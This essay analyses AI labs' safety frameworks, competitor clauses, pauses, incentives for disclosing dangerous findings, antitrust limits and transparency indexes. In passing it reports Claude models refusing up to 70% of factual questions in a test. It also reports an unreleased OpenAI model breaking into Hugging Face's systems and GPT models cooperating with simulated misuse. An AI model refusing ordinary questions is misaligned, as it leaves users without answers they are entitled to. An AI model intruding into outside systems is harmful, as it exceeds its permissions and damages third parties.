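Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find any. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer's obligations depend on what its rivals do. These clauses show how companies think about competition.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A "High" ability makes known kinds of severe harm considerably easier, and a "Critical" one makes a new kind possible. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at either level without adequate safeguards, and to have them in place during development too if the model is Critical.

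OpenAI's clause applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would increase the danger regardless of what OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. It could then relax its requirements in that area, but only after rigorously confirming what the other developer did, judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announcing the change publicly. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share evidence of this.

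When OpenAI announced the framework, it summarised the clause as "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on that line. The full conditions are stricter than the summary suggests. But they still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards in steps, as long as they stay stronger than the other developer's, which is easy if that developer has almost none. The main limit is the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether a change meets it.

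Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions even when it does not invoke the clause. When its internal safety group reviews a model, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. This is a marginal-risk test, which counts only the danger that a release adds to what is already available. OpenAI must make a public announcement only when it formally relaxes its requirements, so it can take a rival's dangerous model into account in an ordinary review without announcing it.

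In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic starts from what it plans to do on its own and promises to do more in certain situations, whereas OpenAI starts from a full set of requirements and may lower them because of a rival. Two of Anthropic's promises involve delay, and both concern "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

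If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second promise applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety case. Anthropic will then match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary. It also promises to make a significant effort to copy any clearly better safety measure that it could adopt at a similar cost, but it doesn't promise to wait until it has done so.

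Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy promised more, setting protections for each level of model ability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes a commitment to pause development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier.

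Anthropic's argument is close to Armstrong's model. Its promise for when it is in the lead resembles the model's Δ/e formula, in that the company will spend time on safety as long as it has a lead. Anthropic gave up the stronger promise because it expected competition to make that promise harmful, but it also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The post concedes that readers could easily have taken the old policy as a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the episode as a matter of trust and asks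 how far Anthropic broke its promises. Even if a company has reserved the right to change a policy, outsiders will put less weight on its next promise after it does so.

The frameworks Google DeepMind and Meta published in February 2025 included less detailed versions of these ideas. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's strictest rule covered models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so it could be less likely to apply if a rival model was equally capable. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) listed both companies, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, as having weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of the four cited competitors.

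The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its panelists share those concerns. That may affect how harshly the panel judged the companies, but readers can easily confirm the changes in Anthropic's published policy.

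### Open-weight rivals in the clauses

OpenAI's clauses refer to "another frontier AI model developer", and Anthropic's to competitors and "other relevant AI developers", without naming open-weight rivals. Google DeepMind's 2025 wording was similarly general. Open-weight developers could still easily trigger the clauses, or stop the more demanding ones from applying.

OpenAI's safeguards against misuse include monitoring users and restricting access, and neither works on a downloaded copy of a model. If an open-weight developer released a model with a capability that OpenAI rates High, it would be hard to argue that the safeguards were comparable, so OpenAI could consider relaxing its own. A closed rival could add such protections later, which would give OpenAI less reason to keep its requirements relaxed, but an open-weight developer could not add them to copies already downloaded.

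A single open-weight follower could also release Anthropic from both of its promises to delay. If the follower were about to build a highly capable model, Anthropic could no longer claim that no competitor would do so soon. A follower that planned to publish the weights would also struggle to show that it had contained catastrophic risk, so the promise to match careful competitors would not apply either. Anthropic's appendix doesn't define "soon" in months, which matters a great deal because open models are about three months behind on general tests.

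Anthropic's policy states that the clauses don't prevent the company from pausing in other circumstances, and that it would strongly consider doing so. But this leaves the decision to the company's judgement when competition is strongest.

Most of the open-weight developers in the institute's index have no comparable promises to weaken. The reviewers told Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish a full safety framework. For safety frameworks, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F, Alibaba and Zhipu a D−, and Anthropic a B−. Openness doesn't fully explain the low grades, because xAI, whose main business is a closed service, received only a D.

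Mistral, a French developer, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight companies, whose customers can add the controls they need. It also argued that it is itself dangerous for a few companies to decide in private what is safe. The first point is fair for a bank that runs a model for its own staff, and fits Tsoy's account of businesses that bear the harm from accidents. It doesn't apply to a user who downloads the model to misuse it.

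### Laboratories that slowed down alone

By late July 2026 the leading American laboratories agreed that AI might soon need a slowdown. According to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), their position was that none of them could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped. The Future of Life Institute had found the same attitude in the companies' statements. They supported a pause only if several well-resourced companies, in China as well as America, stopped together under terms that everyone could verify.

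Three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that it had already paused parts of its AI development unilaterally. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the company's first such pause over safety concerns. OpenAI had concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. In July, a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, though it had shown how urgent they were.

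Anthropic did not immediately follow. A few days earlier, it had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

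These decisions show that a laboratory can sometimes slow down by itself. They fit better with Armstrong's formula, in which a team that is ahead always takes some precautions. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks, which is short compared with a lag of months. Anthropic paused release, and a laboratory can keep training and using a model that it doesn't sell. OpenAI also faced public scrutiny after the intrusion, so some of the harm from carelessness fell on the company itself, as it does on Tsoy's travel agencies.

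The pauses show that a written threshold can matter. OpenAI's framework had committed the company to halting development at the Critical level until it had suitable safeguards, and its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached that level. By then, the company had also begun rewriting the framework, which contained both this commitment and the competitor clause, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

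### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost

A regular delay between generations of models is different from a short pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He wants the law to require this wait.

When a laboratory waits alone, its closest competitor is usually another closed laboratory, because the highest-ranked models are closed. If the law made all the American laboratories wait, they would keep their places relative to one another. Their closest competitors outside the rule would then be the Chinese developers that publish their weights, so the closed laboratories could wait for as long as open models lag behind theirs before losing their lead.

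The amount left would vary considerably across the lag estimates from Raschka, Epoch AI and Barry. The last two rows convert months to days at 30 days per month.

| Lag of the best open-weight model | Left after 60 days | Left after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro when Moonshot published it) | 4 days | None; 26 days behind |
| 93 days (Raschka, 3 December) | 33 days | 3 days |
| About 120 days (Epoch AI's average for early 2026) | 60 days | 30 days |
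| 180 to 210 days (Barry, cybersecurity) | 120 to 150 days | 90 to 120 days |

On Raschka's December figure, the wait would use up 65 to 97% of the lead. In cybersecurity, where the danger from advanced models has been most obvious, it would use up at most half. These estimates assume that open-weight developers keep their normal pace while the closed labs wait. Any that rely on distillation might slow down, because they would have fewer new closed models to learn from.

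Lag compares release dates, so the sum leaves out how long the closed laboratory and the open-weight developer each held their models beforehand. The gap between the two in actual development is

lag + time the closed laboratory held its model − time the open-weight developer held its own.

Laboratories don't routinely publish the dates when they finish their models, so suppose for illustration that a closed laboratory finished a model 60 days before releasing it. Moonshot had held Kimi K3.1 Pro for at least the 12 days between opening its API and publishing the weights. With the 64-day lag at launch, the gap in development would be 64 + 60 − 12, or 112 days. After a 90-day wait, the closed laboratory would still be 22 days ahead, not 26 days behind. If Moonshot had also held its model for 60 days, the development gap would be 64 days again.

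Anthropic's November pause shows how the publicly measured lag between closed and open models can mislead. While the company holds back new models, open-weight developers can catch up with the ones it has already released. If other closed laboratories also held back new models, the measured lag could shrink to nothing while their private lead stayed the same or grew. Rankings would then show a close race, even though the leading laboratories knew they were well ahead.

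Even a large private lead lets a laboratory wait only a limited number of times. If a laboratory starts 180 days ahead and waits 90 days in each generation, while its followers don't wait and otherwise advance at the same speed, its lead is gone after two generations. To keep waiting without falling behind, it would have to gain 90 days on them in every generation or persuade them to wait too. The unreleased models still need careful handling in the meantime, since one has already broken into Hugging Face.

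Outsiders can't check the size of this private lead, so a laboratory that wants to avoid a delay can point to the public lag and argue that it has no time to spare, even if its real lead is larger. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead has the same weakness, because it depends on the company's estimate of its own lead.

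## Why a laboratory shares or withholds safety information

A laboratory has a reason to keep quiet about a dangerous ability in one of its unreleased models, even when it is certain of the danger. A public warning lets people who protect computer systems prepare, but it also gives away part of the laboratory's lead, because rival developers learn that the ability is within reach and may work faster to get it.

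### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

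Anthropic withheld the model from general sale but gave access, through Project Glasswing, to eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar models. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. It described only flaws that developers had already fixed. For many others, it published a hash of the details, which is a short code calculated from a text without revealing it. Once Anthropic releases the details of a flaw, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had them in April.

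These precautions kept the unrepaired flaws from attackers, but rivals still learned a good deal. Anthropic published the model's scores on coding and security tests next to those of its previous best model, although software maintainers don't need these scores to fix bugs. It also attributed the model's hacking ability to general strength in coding and reasoning, so a rival could infer that improving those skills might produce the same ability without a special programme for hacking. Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, was among the partners and could try the model directly.

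*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) quotes an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". The announcement was partly commercial, since it listed the prices that participants would pay once their free use ran out. But a warning can be good advertising and still be true, and at least the flaws that Anthropic described were real, because developers had patched them. Willison (2026) sided with Anthropic on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic's prediction that such abilities would soon spread has also held up, since the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to a later Mythos model in AISI's tests.

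It is harder to tell whether the announcement made anyone hurry. OpenAI soon expanded its own programme that gives security professionals access to its models, but the programme had been running since February, and helping defenders is different from racing. Ding concludes that public records can't show whether OpenAI changed its release schedule. An example from mathematics is clearer evidence that OpenAI reacts to news of others' progress. OpenAI says it began a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

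### When a warning makes a rival speed up

In Ding's mathematical model of this dilemma, a laboratory has just finished a safety test, and a rival is deciding whether to keep to its research plan or speed up, for instance by starting a training run early. Ding calls speeding up "pursuit".

Unlike its rival, the laboratory knows whether the test produced solid evidence of a dangerous ability and whether its own research is advanced. Research is advanced if it has reached a milestone but the rival still has a chance to catch up. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. Among laboratories with solid evidence of a dangerous ability, the share with advanced research is q.

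A laboratory with evidence of a danger can publish a warning or stay silent. It can't invent a warning, because others can verify the evidence. A warning proves that the danger exists, but its rival still has to guess how advanced the laboratory is.

The laboratory gains b from issuing a warning. This includes any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity, and the benefit of defenders acting on the warning, since an accident would hurt the laboratory too. Preparing the warning costs k, which covers work such as checking the evidence and removing details that would help attackers. This cost varies from case to case and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and C. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses K_H and a less advanced one loses K_L. K_H is larger because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead.

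The rival gains more from speeding up if the laboratory is advanced. But speeding up costs money and makes an accident more likely, and proof of the danger raises the harm the rival expects from an accident. The rival therefore speeds up only if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is advanced is at least some threshold u. If catching up with an advanced laboratory is worth 10, catching up with any other is worth nothing, and the money spent and expected harm add up to 4, then u is 0.4.

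When q is no higher than u, warnings never cause pursuit, because even a random laboratory with dangerous findings isn't likely enough to be advanced. When q is higher than u, a warning causes pursuit with probability x, where

x = b/b†, and b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

If b is larger than b†, pursuit is certain.

This example uses q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_L = 1, K_H = 2, C = 4 and b = 0.7. If the rival ignored every warning, advanced and less advanced laboratories would warn equally often. Then 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, so the rival would want to speed up. If it sped up after every warning, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 by warning and a less advanced one would lose 1. Both losses exceed 0.7, so nobody would warn. In the stable outcome with some warnings, b† is 2 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/0.2, or 2.8, so the rival speeds up after 0.7/2.8, or a quarter, of warnings.

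An advanced laboratory expects to lose 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 by warning. That leaves 0.2 of the original 0.7, so it warns only if the burden of preparing the warning is below 0.2, which happens in 5% of cases. A less advanced laboratory expects to lose 0.25 and warns in 11.25% of cases. Even with equally good evidence, advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have more to lose.

The rival takes into account that less advanced laboratories warn more readily, so it puts the chance that a warning comes from an advanced one at 40% rather than 60%. This equals u, so speeding up and waiting are equally good for the rival, and it can do either.

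### Rewards for warning

Suppose a government wants more warnings and offers a reward that raises b from 0.7 to 1.4. If nothing else changes, the results are as follows.

| | b = 0.7 | b = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories with evidence that warn | 5% | 10% |
| Less advanced laboratories with evidence that warn | 11.25% | 22.5% |
| Chance that a warning causes pursuit | 25% | 50% |
| Rival's belief that the laboratory is advanced | 40% | 40% |

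The reward doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so warnings have this effect four times as often. A government that only counted warnings and checked their accuracy would think the policy had worked. It would also find the same mix of advanced and less advanced laboratories among those that warned.

Whether people end up safer depends on how much defenders can do. In Ding's numerical illustration, a warning lets defenders cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while pursuit adds 4. Each warning in the table therefore lowers the risk by an average of 2 points when b is 0.7 and 1 point when b is 1.4. A reward that raises b from 0.7 to 1.4 doubles the number of warnings but halves the benefit of each, so the total benefit stays the same. A smaller reward that raised b to 1.05 would do the most good.

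In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk if they bring the laboratory no outside rewards. The laboratory bears both the burden of issuing a warning and the harm from any pursuit it causes, so it warns only if the protection is worth more to it than both together. Altman's remark matters beyond the quarrel between two companies because a laboratory that also gains publicity and customers from a warning may issue it even when the pursuit it causes outweighs the protection. The guarantee can also fail if a warning protects the laboratory's own users while the rival's haste endangers other people.

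At b = 0.7, complete silence is also an equilibrium. If laboratories expect the rival to treat any warning as a sign of advanced research and to speed up for certain, even a less advanced laboratory would lose 1 by warning and gain only 0.7. No laboratory then warns, so this expectation is never tested. Ding considers this outcome fragile, because a less advanced laboratory has more to gain from breaking the silence and the rival should realise this. At b = 1.4, complete silence is impossible, because a less advanced laboratory with low preparation costs would gain by warning whatever the rival did.

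Ding has not tested the model on data. The model assumes a single rival and warnings that contain no direct information about ability, whereas Anthropic published test scores. The result also depends on the rival being able to catch up, because news of too large a lead would discourage it instead. An open-weight rival could make silence more likely, because every company that hosted the rival's new model could undercut the laboratory that had warned. That would raise K_L, and complete silence is possible whenever b is no higher than K_L.

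### Confidential reports

A laboratory can also warn defenders confidentially, without letting the rival know. A confidential report is usually worth less than a public warning because it reaches fewer defenders. Suppose that a public warning is worth 1.4 and a confidential report 1.2, with the other numbers as before. Pursuit after a public warning then falls from 50% to 10%. Advanced laboratories report 30% of their dangerous findings instead of 10%, and a little over half of those reports are confidential. Less advanced laboratories still report only in public, but their reporting rate rises from 22.5% to 32.5%.

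Pursuit falls because advanced laboratories can now report confidentially instead. If the rival sped up more often, they would all do so, and the remaining public warnings would come from laboratories that weren't worth pursuing. In Ding's example, a confidential channel makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. With the same numbers, there is also an equilibrium in which all reports are confidential and the public receives no warnings.

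Forcing laboratories to publish every dangerous finding would have the opposite effect on the rival. With q at 0.6, 60% of the warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would always speed up. Ding suggests combining voluntary public warnings with compulsory confidential records of safety tests, held by an oversight body that could see what laboratories had chosen not to publish.

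Reports to governments are the closest real equivalent of Ding's confidential channel. Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview's hacking abilities with American officials, and both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let government testers examine models before release. A California law that took effect in January 2026 makes some reporting compulsory. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days, and the law exempts these reports from public-records requests. Developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

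Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, had agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities. Members have good reason to share a trick that defeats everyone's safeguards, but less reason to reveal what an unreleased model can do, because their rivals would see it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Hugging Face did not sign the agreement, so a warning sent only through the Forum would not have reached the main open-weight developers or the platform that distributes their models.

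In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. Neither company had to show the other an unreleased model, so the tests put neither at much of a competitive disadvantage. Competition still limited their cooperation elsewhere. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service, though it said it would continue to allow safety testing.

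### The joint warning about cryptography

On 2 December 2026, three American agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly informed the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no affected algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

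Defenders could act on this warning with very few details. A browser maintainer must know where a bug is to fix it, but here all users need the same remedy, a move to newer "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Rivals still learned that AI models could find such weaknesses, and the companies acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States were also doing research. Withholding the methods makes the work harder to repeat. Omitting the dates is harder to justify on safety grounds, because a date helps an attacker much less than a method. But the dates would help rivals estimate how far ahead the unreleased models were, and would show how long the companies and the government had known before the public did. Outsiders can't tell whether either consideration influenced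 the decision to omit them.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two laboratories and the officials they consult. The three agencies that issued warnings saw no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day. Bitcoin owners couldn't tell whether the weaknesses affected the elliptic-curve mathematics that protects their money.

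The objection is a poor argument for publishing the methods before people have changed their systems, but a better one for letting more independent experts examine the findings in confidence. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid after the American government briefed it. But this is still one government vouching for what another told it, and the public has to trust both.

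### Antitrust limits on safety talks

American antitrust law limits the agreements that competitors can make with each other. A laboratory takes fairly little legal risk by telling a rival about a security flaw, but much more by agreeing with a rival to release models more slowly, because customers would have to wait longer for better products.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country and argue that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to companies asking the government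 for rules or an antitrust exemption. They would also accept a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public statements of support may not be enough. Their case concerns the slowdown, not the exchange of warnings, but company lawyers may discourage both because the two are hard to separate in practice. A conversation about a dangerous new ability soon leads to the question of whether to delay the next model.

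Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The companies' request appears to have been wider than Amodei's wording suggests, since Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that they wanted to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the companies' sincerity because they were asking for more regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

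Open-weight developers have particular reason to worry about a broad antitrust exemption. It would let closed laboratories agree on safety standards, and they might choose standards that depend on monitoring users, which no developer can do once people download a model and run it themselves.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. The Justice Department, for example, can issue a business review letter that tells companies whether it would challenge their plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition. Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe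 structures, and the Court rejected this defence. The decision would make an agreement between laboratories to slow development hard to defend, but is less of an obstacle to sharing technical warnings.

Lawyers have proposed several ways to reduce the remaining uncertainty. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argues that existing law already gives companies more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill to protect legitimate work on security risks. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) proposes relying on state governments instead, because courts generally exempt private conduct from federal antitrust law if a state clearly authorises and actively supervises it. Federal regulators are also revising their guidelines on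 cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to *The Prompt* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). If a laboratory shares only warnings, the competitive disadvantage in Ding's model is probably a bigger deterrent than the law.

### Open sharing and the Open Alignment team

A developer that publishes its safety findings doesn't need an agreement with its rivals to share them, and the public can read them too. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued for this approach in the Financial Times on 10 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. He wants developers to learn from each other's mistakes this way, and to build open-weight models for defence. Wolf also announced an Open Alignment team at Hugging Face. 鲍 reports in *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文* that the team will work on the safety of open models, including cybersecurity,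 and on alignment, which means getting models to behave as intended.

The team does not appear to have published any research, tools or models by early December. It was less than three months old at the time, so the lack of output is weak evidence of whether it will succeed.

Hugging Face has also contributed to open safety work through its Safetensors format, which stores weights in a file that can't run hidden code when opened. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* lists the format among the shared tools of an industry alliance. Hugging Face also held a hackathon with OpenAI and ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools. Participants worked with models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks text against rules the user writes. ROOST's *Open Collaboration in Action* describes some of the projects and cautions that even strong models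 of this kind don't suit every use.

Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* welcomed OpenAI's release of such tools but noted that OpenAI had withheld the rules and examples that guide its own safety systems. Other developers can therefore use the filter without learning what OpenAI has found it needs to block. This fits the incentives in Ding's model, because a general-purpose filter reveals little about OpenAI's progress.

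The institute Ai2 publishes its models' training data and code as well as their weights. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, examined Ai2's preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Ai2 reports that Goodfire predicted how this training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested fixes that preserved the model's other improvements. Outsiders with only the weights could not have traced the behaviour this way, because they would not have had the training examples.

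Open release removes part of the dilemma in Ding's model, because rivals learn little about a developer's progress from a warning about an AI system they can already test. Before release, an open-weight developer has the same reasons for silence as a closed laboratory. After release, its reason is instead that attackers can also read the warning, and the developer can't repair the copies they have already downloaded.

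## What each side discloses and what outsiders can check

A developer can publish a model's weights and say little about its training data, its safety tests or how people have misused the model. Two comparisons of companies on these matters seem to conflict. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities found that open-weight developers disclosed more than closed ones on average, while the Future of Life Institute found that closed laboratories had the best safety practices.

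### Counting disclosures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they had made public about their main model. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money. Thirty cover the model itself, including its size, abilities, risks and safeguards. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and whether the company reports misuse.

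A company earns a point for publishing adequate information, whether the news is good or bad. A company that reports that its safeguard barely works scores as well as one that reports that its safeguard works perfectly. Publishing the weights earns only one of the 100 points directly.

Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct the results or add information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

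The mean score was 41. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and the image company Midjourney, both closed, tied for last with 14. The five open-weight developers averaged 50, and the eight closed ones averaged 35. The open-weight group also scored higher in each of the index's three parts, with the largest lead on what goes into a model.

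Disclosure about safety was poor in both groups. Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and published the results with the model. None published how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so outsiders couldn't tell how many answers the model might have memorised.

The mean score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Companies became more secretive in some respects. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025.

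The 17-point drop probably overstates the change, because the researchers also made the test harder. They kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged and wrote 55 new ones. A company used to get credit for describing its model's abilities in general terms, but now it must list the abilities it trained for to get credit. The index also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 mean would be 49.

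Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies that the researchers contacted in 2024 prepared a report on themselves, but only 30% agreed to in 2025. Many had used the 2024 reports to publish things they had never disclosed before. The researchers searched for the information themselves, with help from an AI agent, for six companies that didn't send a report in 2025, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The agent found relevant material that the human team had missed for all six, so these companies' scores may still be a little low.

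### Grading safety practice

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in its summer 2026 index. It used public documents and a survey of the companies to collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, up to 3 June. Seven AI researchers and governance experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged the grades. The reviewers decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence. They considered whether a company's tests were thorough, who had the power to stop a release, and how the company planned to control much more powerful AI.

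Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas. OpenAI came second and led in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked more with outside testers. Google DeepMind was third. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. No company did better than a C− in existential safety, which concerns preparations against AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The reviewers also marked down the leaders for weakening their pledges to pause.

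xAI's grade shows that keeping weights private doesn't by itself make a developer careful. A closed laboratory can monitor its users and withdraw a dangerous model, but it has to choose to do so. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, or any procedure that linked alarming test results to decisions about release. It dropped from fourth place to seventh, behind the open-weight developers Zhipu and Alibaba.

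### Why the rankings differ

The table compares the two indexes. The fourth column shows the total for the ten indicators in Wan and colleagues' index that cover risks and the safeguards built into a model.

| Company | Main model in 2025 | Transparency score, out of 100 | Risk and safeguard indicators met, out of 10 | Place in the safety index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open-weight | 95 | 9 | Not graded |
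| Writer | Closed | 72 | 4 | Not graded |
| AI21 Labs | Open-weight | 66 | 6 | Not graded |
| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | 7 | 1 |
| Google | Closed | 41 | 3 | 3 |
| Amazon | Closed | 39 | 5 | Not graded |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 7 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 32 | 2 | 8 |
| Meta | Open-weight | 31 | 1 | 4 |
| Alibaba | Open-weight | 26 | 0 | 6 |
| Mistral | Closed | 18 | 1 | 9 |
| Midjourney | Closed | 14 | 0 | Not graded |
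| xAI | Closed | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Zhipu | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | 5 |

Much of the conflict between the two indexes arises because they cover different companies. IBM and AI21 Labs raise the open-weight average for transparency, but the institute didn't grade either of them. Of the eight companies that appear in both indexes, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take the top three places in both. Those three average 41 for transparency, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30. So among the best-known rivals, the closed laboratories were also more transparent.

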